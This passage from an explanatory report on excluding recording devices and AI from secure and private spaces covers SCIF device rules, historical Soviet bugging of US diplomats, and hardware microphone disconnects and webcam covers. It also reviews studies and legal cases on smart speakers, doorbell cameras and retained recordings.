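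On May 4, 2026, the Center withdrew the requirement for improvement plans, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*. That left version 1.5.1 in force with no uniform deadline. The Center also said that a revised standard was coming and that existing rooms would not be exempt. Fisher was still giving the 2028 deadline in July 2026. Cushman & Wakefield advises contractors to keep building, though as a property company it has an interest in giving that advice.

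### Which devices may come in

Shielded walls offer little protection against a recorder that someone carries in and out. The Center sorts portable electronics into three classes by what they can do.

| Risk | Capabilities | Examples | Condition for entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | No recording or transmitting | Calculators, receive-only pagers and radios | The official may admit them as they are |
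| Medium | Can record or transmit, but someone can physically disable those functions | Voice-only mobile phones, tablets, devices with microphones | Staff first reduce the risk to low |
| High | Can record or transmit, and is hard or impossible to make safe | Smartphones, cameras, devices with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | Official business only, on a government or contractor device, with the risk reduced to low |

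If an agency allows recording devices into its SCIFs, other agencies need not allow them into theirs. If someone takes a device abroad and leaves it unattended, no one may bring it into a SCIF again.

Rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) classify devices by whether they can record or transmit, regardless of how intelligent they are. These rules work well against an outside AI, which needs a sensor in the room however capable it is. They do nothing about an AI on an approved computer. The War Department has agreed to run commercial models on its classified networks, so an AI may be reading documents in a room where fitness watches are forbidden. A SCIF keeps out AI only if its officials choose not to approve any.

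Medical devices are a harder case, because officials cannot simply tell someone to leave a hearing aid or an insulin pump in a locker. Disability law applies, and the Center requires at least a technical review of each device. In 2025 it was drafting a common system that would give each device a code for its capabilities and each SCIF a code for the technologies that threaten it. Officials could then compare the two codes instead of starting a new review at every agency.

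Some equipment in the room may also stay connected to the outside. The Center generally bans electronic systems with parts on both sides of the wall, but it makes exceptions for systems approved by the official, needed for security or required by safety rules. A fire-alarm speaker is the usual example. A loudspeaker is built much like a microphone and can work as one under some conditions, so a one-way announcement system must have an amplifier on the line. The Center allows two-way systems only when absolutely necessary, and they must alert the people in the room before any sound can leave it.

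Heating, lighting and power controls may also have outside connections. The Center requires owners to list each connection on the room's official checklist, along with its purpose (such as remote monitoring or control) and its protection against misuse, but does not ban these connections outright. An AI that managed the building could learn from the air conditioning when people were meeting in a SCIF, even if it received no sound from the room.

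Officials must presume that any telephone whose model is not on an approved list passes sound from the room onto its cord, even when nobody is using it, unless a technical investigation shows otherwise. Staff must also label every cable that enters the room and remove unused wires, or strip and ground them if removal is impractical.

### Forbidden devices in the Energy Department's secure areas

These rules rely on people noticing what they are carrying. The Department of Energy's *Managing Controlled Articles in Security Areas* (2025) describes a rising number of cases in which people brought unapproved recording or transmitting devices, some of which stayed there for long periods, into areas for classified work. The Department oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, so its staff have more reason than most to be careful.

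In one case, an employee installed two test cameras in a secure room and aimed them at computer screens authorised to show classified information. The cameras sent video of the screens over an unclassified network. Somebody reported this, but nobody investigated, and the cameras stayed in place for more than a year. After a second report, staff removed them and quickly toured the site's other secure rooms, where they found dozens of unapproved devices.

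In another case, a room's entry controls were so strict that the employees' own manager could not go in without telling them first. The employees brought in forbidden devices and broke other security rules, which the Department blames on the loss of management control.

In the third case, an employee discovered by accident that a government laptop's microphone was on and recording. The purchase contract had required the supplier to physically disable the microphone, which is a strong measure, but the supplier had not done so and nobody had checked. The laptop had been in the secure area for over a year, and a wider search turned up more laptops with the same fault.

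The Department attributes the problem to people who did not know that their possessions could transmit, people who had too little training, and a few who deliberately ignored the rules. Its examples of things that may contain Bluetooth include tennis shoes, cups and coffee pots. Smart glasses, which some armed forces now restrict, add to the problem because they look like ordinary glasses.

Sites also handled violations inconsistently. Some investigators independently verified whether anyone had been discussing secrets near a forbidden phone, while others only asked its owner. Approvals for devices often remained in effect after the reason for them had ended. One site required every approval to be renewed each year but never decided who would renew them, so the devices stayed indefinitely.

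The Department recommends random checks, physical searches of rooms, and automatic alerts for people about to enter with a device. It calls an employee's own check before entry "the last defense". It does not estimate how many devices enter each year or how many its staff miss, and it acknowledges that some incidents go unreported, so the cases cannot establish how often the rules fail. They do show that a forbidden sensor can remain for a year in a room with strong locks and trained staff, even after someone has reported it.

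### Three discoveries in Moscow

The rules on builders, materials and equipment are easier to understand in light of what Soviet intelligence did to American diplomats in Moscow.

In August 1945, a group of Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador, Averell Harriman, a carved wooden copy of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the study of the ambassador's residence for seven years with a listening device hidden inside. The device had no battery or wires and worked only while Soviet operators aimed a radio signal at it from outside.

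US officials began looking for a listening device after a British radio operator in Moscow overheard American voices on the air, but early searches found nothing. In 1952, Ambassador George Kennan dictated aloud in his study to get the Soviet operators to switch the device on, and a technician traced the signal to the seal. The State Department then searched more often and with better equipment. The US kept the discovery quiet until 1960, when its ambassador to the United Nations displayed the seal at the Security Council.

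The seal would have been hard to place in the Center's three classes, because the classes work only when officials know what a device can do, and no one who looked at the seal could see that it did anything.

*Learning from the Enemy*, Sharon Maneki's history for the National Security Agency, describes the second operation, which targeted typing. Between 1976 and 1984, Soviet intelligence hid devices in 16 IBM electric typewriters at the Moscow embassy and the Leningrad consulate. The devices sensed the movement of the typing mechanism and sent the text out by radio, so encrypting a message afterwards did not protect it. Embassy staff had trusted the typewriters and how they were shipped. The Soviets probably altered the machines while Soviet customs held them.

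Americans had a warning in 1978, when they found an antenna in an embassy chimney but could not work out what it was for. The decisive clue came from an allied government that had found a bug in its own equipment. In 1984, the National Security Agency replaced the embassy's electronic equipment, shipped about eleven tons of the old equipment home and X-rayed it until a technician saw something odd in a typewriter. Officials then tightened control over how office machines travelled to embassies. Maneki notes that the Soviets already took such precautions, barring their staff from typing secrets on electric machines and sending manual typewriters to their embassies by diplomatic pouch.

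The third case was an entire building, the new US embassy in Moscow. Construction began in 1979, and Soviet workers cast many of the concrete parts off-site, where no American could watch. US officials expected some bugs but trusted that they could find and disable them later. Inspectors who X-rayed the structure found so much surveillance equipment embedded in the concrete that nobody could be confident of removing it. The US expelled the Soviet workers in August 1985.

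Congress changed the law in 1987. Before building work starts on an embassy that will hold classified material, the secretary of state must now certify to Congress that adequate steps have been taken to keep the project secure. In Moscow, American workers eventually removed the embassy's top two floors and built four new ones with materials from the US, and the building opened in 2000. The Center's chapters on SCIFs abroad reflect this experience in their rules for buying, transporting and storing construction materials securely.

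Routine searches did not find the bugs in the seal or the typewriters. The Americans found the first only after a broadcast was overheard, and the second only after a tip from an ally. Other bugs may never have been found, and some of them may have lasted longer than the seven and eight years of these two operations.

### Sensing from outside the room

A spy can sometimes eavesdrop on a room without putting a device in it. Sound makes objects vibrate, and light or radio waves can carry information about those vibrations out of the room. In 2014, Abe Davis and colleagues recovered intelligible speech from silent high-speed video of a crisp packet, filmed through soundproof glass from about 15 feet away. Soundproof glass therefore may not stop someone outside from recovering a conversation.

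Radio can also reveal people behind ordinary walls, because some of the signal passes through, bounces off their bodies and returns. In 2018, Mingmin Zhao and colleagues at MIT trained a neural network on radio reflections and matching camera images. The network could estimate people's postures from the radio signal alone, even through walls, although it had not been trained on any through-wall examples. It could also pick the right person out of 100 about 83% of the time.

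Newer work uses ordinary equipment. In 2025, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reported that they could identify people from normal Wi-Fi traffic with almost 100% accuracy in a study of 197 volunteers, who did not need to carry a device. That year, the standards body IEEE published 802.11bf, which adds sensing to Wi-Fi's official functions. These results concern who is present and how they move, which is much easier to detect than speech. They come from controlled experiments, none of which tested a shielded room.

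Shielding works particularly well against this kind of sensing because the signal has to cross the wall twice. A 40 dB shield weakens the signal by 40 dB in each direction, for a total of 80 dB, or a factor of 100 million. Shielding would have hampered the Great Seal bug in the same way, since it also relied on a radio signal from outside.

An unshielded plasterboard wall does little to block radio signals, however good its sound rating. Under version 1.5, a specialist orders shielding because of the electronic equipment in a SCIF and the signals it might leak. The Center also recommends shielding where outside radio interference is a concern. A room with no computers, where people only talk, might therefore have no radio shielding.

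## Switches and covers that disable microphones and cameras

Requiring people to leave their devices at the door, as in a SCIF, is impractical in most homes and offices because the occupants want their laptops, phones and voice assistants close by. They can instead keep the devices and temporarily turn off the microphones or cameras.

People often call a switch that disables a microphone or camera a kill switch. In debates about AI safety, the same term means a way to shut down an AI system that is doing harm. A microphone switch leaves the AI running without sound from that device. Someone who wants no AI to overhear a bedroom needs the sensor switch, because shutting down one AI leaves the microphone working for other programs, and they have no control over most of the AI systems that might receive a recording. Some devices also have a switch for their radios, such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth,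 which temporarily keeps recordings from leaving the device but does not stop the device from making them.

### Settings, buttons, switches and tape

The common ways to turn off a sensor differ in what the user has to take on trust.

| Design | How it works | What the user must trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software setting | The operating system withholds sound or images from apps | The operating system has no serious flaw, and nobody has taken control of it |
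| Mute button | The user presses a button, which may change the software or break a circuit | The maker has described truthfully what the button does |
| Hardware disconnect | A physical break stops the sensor's signal, and software cannot reverse it | The maker wired it correctly, and it still works |
| Opaque cover | Tape or a shutter keeps light from the lens | The material is opaque, and somebody has put it in place |

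Mute buttons are the hardest to classify, because two that look the same may work differently. *Powering for Privacy* (Do, Arora et al., 2023) reports that Amazon says its Echo smart speakers have a hardware switch behind the button. An Echo may therefore have a real hardware disconnect, but the switch is inside the case, so the owner has to rely on Amazon's claim.

Covers work well on cameras and badly on microphones. Some people put a towel over a smart speaker, but sound passes through most materials, and users can't easily tell how much the microphone still picks up.

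As AI becomes more capable, the method in the first row of the table becomes less reliable, but the method in the last row stays about as reliable because software cannot remove tape.

### Apple's microphone disconnect

Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes a circuit that cuts off a Mac laptop's built-in microphone when someone closes the lid. Apple designed the circuit to prevent any software on the laptop from turning the microphone back on while the lid is closed, including programs with the highest operating system privileges and the software on Apple's security chip.

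Apple used to write that the disconnect "prevents any software" from using the microphone (quoted in Gruber, 2020). It now writes that the disconnect is "designed to prevent" this, a weaker claim because it describes an intention. The change may only be legal caution.

All Mac laptops with Apple's own processors have the microphone disconnect, as do the Intel models with the T2 security chip. Nearly all of them use hardware alone to disconnect the microphone. The exception, by implication, is the 15-inch MacBook Pro from 2018. 9to5Mac's *2020 iPad Pro first model with microphone hardware disconnect privacy feature* dates the first Macs with the disconnect to 2018. iPads from 2020 onwards have it too, but it works only when the iPad is in a closed case that meets Apple's accessory standard. Apple's page lists no iPhones.

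A sensor detects that the lid has closed, for instance from a magnetic field or the angle of the hinge, and sends a signal through logic that nobody can reprogram. Depending on the model, that logic either turns off the lines that carry sound data to the main processor or stops an input the microphone needs to run, such as its clock signal. Apple calibrates some lid sensors in the factory and then permanently locks the sensitive settings. The logic may wait up to half a second before it cuts off the microphone, which is long enough for someone to say a word or two.

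Apple leaves the camera connected because the closed lid blocks its view. The lid does not keep sound out, so the microphone needs its own disconnect circuit. When the lid is open, the disconnect does nothing, and the user must rely on software settings and an indicator light. Closing the lid also does not turn off the separate microphone in a wireless headset on the desk.

Other makers sell switches that work while the device is in use. *Smart Webcam Cover* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2021) cites the Librem 14, from the American company Purism, as an example of a laptop with a kill switch wired to the webcam. The laptop has two switches, one for the camera and microphone together and one for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Purism's Librem 5 phone has a third, for the mobile network. Because the camera and microphone share a switch, an owner who wants to join a call without being visible still needs a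 cover or a software setting. The owner must also remember to use the switches, whereas people close a laptop's lid anyway.

### Webcam covers and indicator lights

Most laptops have a small light that comes on when the camera does. The light is a reliable sign that the camera is on or off only if the camera cannot run without it, and on some laptops it could. In 2014, Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway showed that software alone could keep the light off while the camera recorded on certain MacBooks. News reports have also alleged that US law enforcement agencies used malware to do this on suspects' computers.

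Many people have responded by covering the lens. In a 2019 survey for the computer maker HP, 59% of Americans said they did this. Rather than rely only on what people said, Machuletz, Sendt and colleagues (2016), in *Users protect their privacy if they can*, interviewed 113 people using laptops in libraries, cafés, trains and other public places, and noted whether each webcam had a cover. People's attitudes to covers helped explain who used one. Their attitudes to privacy in general had no clear effect, so people who leave their webcams uncovered may still mind being watched.

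Covers fail mostly because people forget them. In a survey of 200 Americans who used covers, Do and colleagues found that 61.5% could recall a recent time when they had left the webcam uncovered but would have wanted it covered. The researchers did not ask how often this happened because people remember such frequencies poorly. A single lapse may matter much more to someone who holds confidential meetings in the room than to someone who worries about a burglar.

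Apple warns customers not to close a MacBook with a cover over the camera, because the cover may break the screen. A badly placed cover can also block the light sensor that adjusts the screen's brightness.

### Three principles and three prototypes

In *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the appeal of tape becomes the basis of a design method. People trust tape because they have known since childhood that they cannot be seen through a solid object. Few of them know what has changed inside a speaker when its mute light comes on. The paper proposes three principles for sensors that people would trust in the same way:

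- Direct physical manipulation: the user turns the sensor on or off by a physical act whose effect they understand, like drawing a curtain.
- Perceptible assurance: the user can tell whether the sensor is on, and the sign depends physically on the sensor's state, for instance because both use the same power supply.
- Intent-aligned activation: the sensor comes on only when the user deliberately turns it on, and goes off by itself when they have finished.

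Do and colleagues mainly consider a remote attacker who never touches the device. This could be a criminal who has broken in over the network, or an "honest but curious" manufacturer or app developer that obeys the law but gains from collecting as much data as possible. An AI that had taken over the device's software would also fit the description, provided it had no human helper in the room.

The first of the three prototypes is the Smart Webcam Cover, a film over the lens that stays opaque unless a current flows through it. A detector over the laptop's camera light turns the film opaque when the light goes out, and the user has to press a button to clear it. An earlier version cleared automatically whenever the camera light came on, until an interviewee pointed out that anyone who controlled the light could open the cover. The device has no data connection to the laptop, and the film stays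 opaque if the battery runs out. A little blurred light still gets through, and one interviewee worried that this would show an intruder whether the room was lit, and so perhaps whether anyone was at home.

Twenty people who used webcam covers, half of them from the earlier interviews, watched videos of the smart cover and an ordinary one and rated both out of five. The smart cover got a median rating of 5 for whether it would always be closed when they wanted it closed, and the ordinary one got 3. Both scored 4 for whether they would block the lens completely. Nobody handled the device, so the ratings reflect how convincing it looked on video.

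The second prototype, Candid Mic, is a microphone in a hinged case. Its designers first interviewed ten people who avoided smart speakers for privacy reasons, and several said they would trust a switch more if they could see a physical gap in the circuit. The wires that power the microphone meet at the hinge and visibly separate when the user closes the case. The power comes from light-sensitive cells inside the case, which produce none in the dark. A patch of material shows green when it has power and magenta when it does not. Candid Mic only partly meets the third principle, because it stays on until someone closes it.

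The third prototype, described in *On-demand RFID* (Do, Cheng and colleagues), is a tag rather than a camera or microphone. It resembles the tags in contactless bank cards and door fobs, which have no battery and respond to any suitable reader that comes close enough. The prototype's antenna has a gap that a red conductive liquid fills when the user presses the tag. When the user lets go, trapped air pushes the liquid back. An attacker would have to be nearby with a reader. Seventeen people rated how confident they were that such a reader could not read the tag without their consent. They trusted it more than an ordinary tag, even one in a signal-blocking wallet.

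### The hidden microphone in the Candid Mic test

In a study by Do and colleagues, sixteen people with privacy concerns about smart speakers tried Candid Mic and an Amazon Echo Dot, then rated how sure they were that each device could not pick up their voices when muted. The median rating was 5 for Candid Mic and 2.5 for the Echo. Fourteen people rated Candid Mic higher, one rated the Echo higher, and one rated them equally.

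The researchers simulated the device for the study because the working prototype needed steady light and a precise position. A hidden microphone in the room, rather than the one participants held, picked up their commands. A researcher behind a one-way mirror passed the commands to Amazon's Alexa app when the case was open and stopped when it was closed. A concealed battery powered the coloured indicator. Two participants came closer to the truth than those who were confident in the device. One said of the visible gap in the wires that "potentially it could be deception", and the other suspected that the indicator might run on a separate circuit.

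The researchers explained this to participants afterwards, and the simulation was a reasonable way to study trust. The simulation also shows that someone can trust a disconnected circuit while another microphone in the room is working. The comparison was a little unfair to the Echo, because the researchers didn't tell participants that it has a hardware switch. Many participants had a background in computer science, so people in general might respond differently.

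Do and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that a company could use their principles for "privacy theater", which looks impressive but offers little protection. For example, a maker could hide an energy store in a microphone like Candid Mic to keep it running after the visible break. The principles protect people from a manufacturer that misuses its software, but much less from one that builds deceptive hardware.

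The Privacy Hat, an experimental mute control, shows that a device can look like a physical cover but work electronically, even when nobody means to deceive. Tiefenau, Gerlitz and colleagues (2019), in *Making Privacy Graspable*, proposed that people mute a smart speaker by placing an object on top of it, so that everyone in the room could see that it was off. In the prototype, a distance sensor detects the object and a small computer triggers the speaker's ordinary mute button. Someone who relies on the hat therefore has to trust the sensor and the computer as well as the button.

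### What would prove that a sensor is off

Owners can test a webcam cover by checking the picture with the cover on. If the picture is black, the lens is getting no useful light, and no program can recover a view of the room from it. A similar test is much less informative for a microphone. If a recording app captures only silence after someone presses mute, that shows only that the app received no sound. A software mute would produce the same silence, but a change to the software could undo it.

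Better evidence would come from an engineer who opened the device, confirmed that the switch interrupts every path by which sound could leave the microphone, and measured the circuit while there was noise in the room. The engineer would also need to repeat the measurement while software with full control of the machine tried to record. A published circuit description like Apple's helps because it gives the engineer a specific claim to check. The engineer should be independent of the maker and buy the devices from an ordinary shop, since the maker could supply a specially prepared one.

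Even a careful test covers only the units tested. The Energy Department's contract, for example, required laptops with disabled microphones, but the microphones in the laptops that arrived were not disabled. A buyer with a few secret rooms can inspect every laptop, but a family has to rely on the maker's reputation or someone else's test.

### How owners use mute buttons and plugs

A switch that works perfectly still protects only the people who use it. For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub interviewed 17 smart-speaker users, who also kept diaries, and 17 people who did not own a smart speaker. They found that users rarely touched the privacy controls, which did not suit their needs well. The people who most distrusted the companies had often responded by not buying a speaker.

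In *Blackout and Obfuscator*, Chandrasekaran, Linden and colleagues (2018) visited 24 households and asked 30 people to compare three ways of stopping a smart speaker from listening: its own mute button, a remote-controlled plug that cut the power, and a device that drowned out the microphone with ultrasound. The participants all found the mute button the least convenient, because they had to walk over to a speaker they had bought to give orders to from across the room. The plug worked from a distance, but the speaker took a long time to restart after the power was cut.

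The participants trusted the added devices more than the built-in button, largely because a different company would have made them. A separate maker has less to gain from recordings, but its product may still not work, and the study did not measure how well either device protected anyone. Participants also disliked having to remember whether the speaker was on or off, and the lights did not help much. The plug's red light showed that the speaker had power, but some people took it for a fault. On the Echo Dot, a red ring means that the microphone is muted.

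Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, studied 16 smart-speaker owners in Saudi Arabia, who drew maps of their homes, kept diaries and then gave interviews. Muting and unplugging were common. One woman said she unplugged her speaker because she did not trust the mute button. Others kept their speakers on and watched what they said near them, or moved them to rooms where guests would not go. About half checked the speaker's logs or adjusted its settings, while the rest did not know how or found the choices confusing.

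Unplugging is the strongest of these measures for a speaker without a battery, because the owner can see that the cable is out. It is also the most disruptive, so people tend to save it for conversations they already know are sensitive. Anything private that comes up unexpectedly is left unprotected.

All these studies are small and rely mainly on people's accounts of their habits. Tiefenau and colleagues planned to give people modified speakers that would log every use of the mute control for four weeks, but their 2019 paper reports only a discussion with four owners. Two of the owners described muting their speakers, one before bed and the other during sensitive conversations.

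### Other sensors and other people's devices

A microphone switch turns off one kind of sensor, but some devices have many more. Do and colleagues mention Mites, a sensor board for smart buildings whose nine sensors measure vibration, temperature, motion, light and humidity, among other things. With its microphone disconnected, such a board could still show that people were in the room and roughly when they left.

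The switch also affects only one device. A person might close a laptop, unplug a speaker and turn off a phone, and then hold a private conversation beside a visitor's tablet. In the Saudi study, one man said that his family did not know about the smart speaker in his bedroom, so they could not ask him to mute it. Another participant recalled a female guest who knew that a device with a camera was present and was uncomfortable near it.

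Do and colleagues limit their principles to devices that people own and operate themselves. They doubt that trust is a reasonable goal when an employer or the police control the sensor, because the people being observed have no say in when it runs. Between private individuals, the difficulty is partly social. Earlier research they cite found that owners tend to treat bystanders' privacy as secondary, and that letting guests control a host's devices can cause friction.

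One proposal is to let bystanders send a signal to other people's cameras. *BLINDSPOT* (2025) describes a prototype that recognises a hand gesture, a light beacon or a radio tag, and includes a questionnaire on whether users would feel self-conscious making the gesture in a café. Even a signal that works well protects the bystander only if the camera's maker has built in support for it and the owner has not turned that support off. The bystander is therefore relying on a rule and on software, the two weakest kinds of boundary.

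A switch can protect only what is said or done after someone uses it. If a smart speaker has already sent a conversation to its maker, muting the speaker does not undo that.

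## What smart-home devices recorded and kept

Once sound or video has left a home, the people who live there depend on the promises of the company that received it. Companies have promised that a device has no hidden microphone, that it listens only when someone calls it, that recordings are deleted on request and that strangers don't watch them. Some have promised to keep certain data in the house, or not to store it for long.

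Each of these promises has at least one well-known case against it, but the evidence varies in quality. Google admitted one failure, and university researchers measured another. Several others are known mainly from accusations that a company settled without a trial.

### A microphone missing from the specifications

In February 2019, Google told owners of Nest Secure, a home alarm system, that they could now use it to talk to Google Assistant. Fortune (2019) reported that the product's published specifications had never listed the microphone this feature requires.

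Google called the omission an error and said that the microphone "was never intended to be a secret". According to the company's statement in Nextgov's *The Microphones That May Be Hidden in Your Home* (2019), the microphone had never been on and would work only if a user enabled it. Google had included it for the Assistant and also planned to use it to detect sounds such as breaking glass. Fortune reported that the privacy group EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to try to make Google sell Nest and give up any data it had wrongfully obtained from Nest's customers.

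Nobody has shown that the microphone recorded anyone. But an owner who wanted no microphones in the bedroom and checked every device's specifications would still have kept the alarm there. They would also have had no warning that Google could add a voice assistant without sending new equipment.

### Accidental activations

A smart speaker has to process sound all the time to detect its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Companies usually promise that the speaker sends them sound only after it detects that word.

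Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, tested this promise at Northeastern University in Boston and Imperial College London. They played 134 hours of television from 12 Netflix shows to speakers running the Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft assistants. A camera recorded the lights that show a speaker has activated, and a wireless access point logged what each speaker sent over the internet. The researchers discarded every case in which a character said the wake word, then used the subtitles to find out what had activated the speaker in the rest.

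The study found no evidence that the speakers recorded constantly. They did activate by mistake, and almost every time, they sent the sound to the company's computers. Across all the shows, Apple's HomePod averaged 0.38 accidental activations an hour, while Microsoft's assistant and an older Echo Dot set to respond to "Echo" averaged 0.40. The highest rate for one device and one show was 0.95 an hour, for a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. "I'm sorry" could activate Siri, and "pickle" could activate the Echo.

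If accidental activations come at random at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of at least one in t hours is

1 − e^(−rt).

For a HomePod and a one-hour conversation, that gives about a 32% chance of a recording. Only a tenth of the HomePod's activations lasted ten seconds or more, so the chance of a recording that long during the hour is about 4%. A household that talks near such a speaker every day should therefore expect it to record many fragments of conversation over a year, but seldom a whole discussion.

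These figures are rough because television dialogue differs from family conversation, and the speakers activated more often when speech was unclear or in a foreign language. The speakers tested are also at least six years old, and Amazon's seemed to make fewer mistakes as the researchers repeated the tests.

Owners can't easily check their own speakers for this fault. The researchers repeated most of the experiments 12 times, and most activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repetitions, so a phrase that doesn't activate a speaker in one test may still activate it later. Owners can review the recordings afterwards if the company shows them. Amazon's and Google's lists of recordings matched what the researchers had observed, while Apple and Microsoft did not let users see the recordings stored in the cloud.

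### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

In 2019, customers sued Apple and Google over accidental recordings. In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), a federal court in California approved a $95 million settlement for US owners of devices with Siri. The settlement covers people whose private communications Apple obtained, or shared with third parties, because of an unintended activation between September 2014 and the end of 2024.

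Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), claimants had to confirm under oath that Siri had activated by mistake during a conversation they meant to be private. They could receive at most $20 per device, for up to five devices. Apple denied all wrongdoing but agreed to confirm that it had permanently deleted the individual Siri recordings it collected before October 2019. This leaves open whether it still held some of them more than five years later.

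The Google case ended on October 13, 2026, when a judge gave final approval to a $68 million settlement. As Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, the plaintiffs alleged that devices recorded people who had not said "Hey Google" or pressed a button, and that some recordings went to outside contractors without consent. Google denies wrongdoing. About 1.49 million people filed claims. Device buyers can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people claiming for recordings about $2 to $10.

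Neither case produced a verdict. In the Google case, the court had earlier declined to let users with accidental recordings sue as a group, and let only the buyers' claims about broken contracts and unfair competition proceed as a class action. As a result, there was no trial on behalf of everyone affected over the claim that matters most for an exclusion zone, that the device recorded people without permission.

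The number of claims is also a poor measure of how many people the devices recorded. Some people probably filed claims based on a vague memory, and many others probably never heard of the settlement or knew that a recording existed. The laboratory tests are better evidence of how often smart speakers activate by mistake, though they cannot show what the companies did with real customers' recordings.

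### Recordings that survived deletion

In May 2023, the FTC announced an action against Amazon over Alexa, its voice assistant. According to the FTC's summary of the complaint, Amazon assured users that they could delete their voice recordings and location data, then kept some of this information for years. It kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them. Even when a parent asked, Amazon failed to remove the transcripts of the child's speech from all its databases. It also used unlawfully retained data to improve Alexa.

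Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty. The order also requires it to delete children's inactive accounts and forbids it to create or improve any product using data that customers have asked it to delete.

The Department of Justice, which filed the case, used milder language than the FTC had in its announcement. It alleged that Amazon "on some occasions failed to delete" everything users had asked it to. Amazon replied that it had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching the children's service, and that parents had to give consent and could choose how long it kept recordings.

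A parent could see whether a recording had disappeared from the Alexa app but could not check Amazon's other databases. The surviving transcripts were arguably worse for privacy than surviving audio, because text is easier to search and takes up almost no space.

### Videos that strangers watched

On the same day, the FTC brought a case against Ring, an Amazon subsidiary that sells doorbells and indoor security cameras. According to the complaint, quoted by Good Morning America, Ring put no technical or procedural limits on employees' ability to download, save or transfer customers' videos before July 2017. One employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women's cameras, picking cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom".

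This went on for several months, until another employee noticed. The FTC says Ring could not determine how many others had done the same, because it lacked even a basic system for monitoring who opened which video.

Attackers also used stolen or guessed passwords to reach the accounts of about 55,000 US customers. Customers had bought the cameras to watch their own rooms, but some attackers spoke through them to threaten families and shout racist abuse at children, and some changed device settings.

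Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds. The FTC's order also required it to delete any customer videos from before 2018 that it had kept, along with any work products derived from them. Ring also had to delete models and algorithms it had built from videos it reviewed unlawfully, which it could have kept if the order had covered only the videos.

In 2020, workers in Venezuela labelled household images from robot vacuums to train the AI in iRobot's Roombas, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). The workers posted at least 15 of the images to social media groups where they discussed their jobs. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child.

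The pictures came from test machines used by employees and paid volunteers who had signed agreements. iRobot stressed that they included no customer data, so the case doesn't show that an ordinary Roomba sent such pictures to anyone. The agreements that testers gave to the magazine said iRobot might use the images for purposes such as machine learning, but never explicitly mentioned that other people would look at them. One tester, who works in IT for a bank, thought iRobot had disclosed the filming responsibly, but he objected to how a contractor had been able to take the images out of the system.

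In the Alexa, Ring and Roomba cases, the companies wanted the recordings partly to train AI, so a resident who wanted to keep AI from observing the home had in effect helped to train it. Training is also why so many people saw the pictures, since someone had to label them before the software could learn from them.

### An option that Amazon withdrew

Some Echo owners could once turn on "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting that processed the audio of their requests on the device instead of sending it to Amazon. Amazon ended the option on March 28, 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* dates the email notifying customers to March 14, two weeks earlier.

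Amazon explained that it was adding generative AI features to Alexa that depend on its cloud's computing power. It switched the affected customers to the "Don't save recordings" setting.

Removing the option affected few people. It had worked on only three Echo models, for US customers who used them in English, and Amazon said less than 0.03% of customers had turned it on. That doesn't mean the rest were content to send recordings, since many owned a model without the option or had probably never heard of it.

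The replacement gives those who did use it weaker protection. The old setting kept audio from reaching Amazon, which a researcher could check by monitoring the speaker's traffic. Now Amazon receives the audio and customers have to trust the company to delete it, less than two years after the FTC accused it of failing to delete recordings. Amazon could make this change after people had bought the speaker because the setting was part of software the company controlled, whereas it could not have removed a physical switch remotely.

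### The Nest doorbell video

In February 2026, someone abducted 84-year-old Nancy Guthrie from her home near Tucson, Arizona. The local sheriff said that her Google Nest doorbell camera was disconnected that night and that its software then detected movement, but that there was no video because she had no paid subscription and newer data had overwritten the footage. On February 10, the FBI released video of a masked person at her door. Its director said investigators had recovered the footage from "residual data located in backend systems", according to Michigan Public's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage* (2026).

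Google stores some video for people who don't pay. Google's *Delete video history and snapshots* says these clips expire after three or six hours, depending on the device model. It also says that nobody can recover video history once a customer deletes it, and adds, "We don't keep backups." But Android Authority's *Nest Cam footage recovered in kidnap case sparks privacy fears* (2026) cites a Nest privacy page warning that deleted data may remain in backups. The article also notes that the limit of a few hours applies to the history users can see, and that Google publishes no such limit for its internal systems.

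Neither Google nor the FBI explained in detail how the recovery worked. A Consumer Reports specialist quoted in *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie's smart camera was disconnected* (Riddle and Liedtke, 2026) said that Google routinely deletes footage from customers without subscriptions, but that investigators can still retrieve it if they ask before new data overwrites it. Disconnecting the camera may have helped. Jim Jones, who directs the digital forensics program at George Mason University, told NPR that footage is a little safer once a camera loses power, because it stops making recordings that could overwrite the footage.

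The recovery is therefore consistent with slow, ordinary deletion and does not prove that Google secretly archives everyone's video. It shows that "expired" can mean the owner has lost access while the company still has a copy. Most people would be glad that investigators found this video, but a householder who skipped the subscription to leave no record of visitors would have been wrong about what Google held.

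Riddle and Liedtke also found that, according to Google's privacy policy, users "may not see a visual indicator" when a camera that recorded while offline later sends its footage. The camera may therefore be sending footage even when its light is off.

### What the 2026 assistants send and keep

Voice assistants built on large language models, such as Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home, can hold a conversation instead of answering single commands. This gives companies a reason to make them listen for longer and remember more.

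Amazon says in *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* that an Echo doesn't store sound or send it to the cloud until it detects the wake word or someone presses a button. It then sends the request and a fraction of a second of sound from before the wake word. When a customer joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode for compatible devices, which lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. An indicator shows when the device is recording. Dubois and colleagues could treat every recording without a wake word as a mistake, but with Follow Up Mode some of those recordings are intentional. It may also be harder to tell a request from a remark to someone else in the room.

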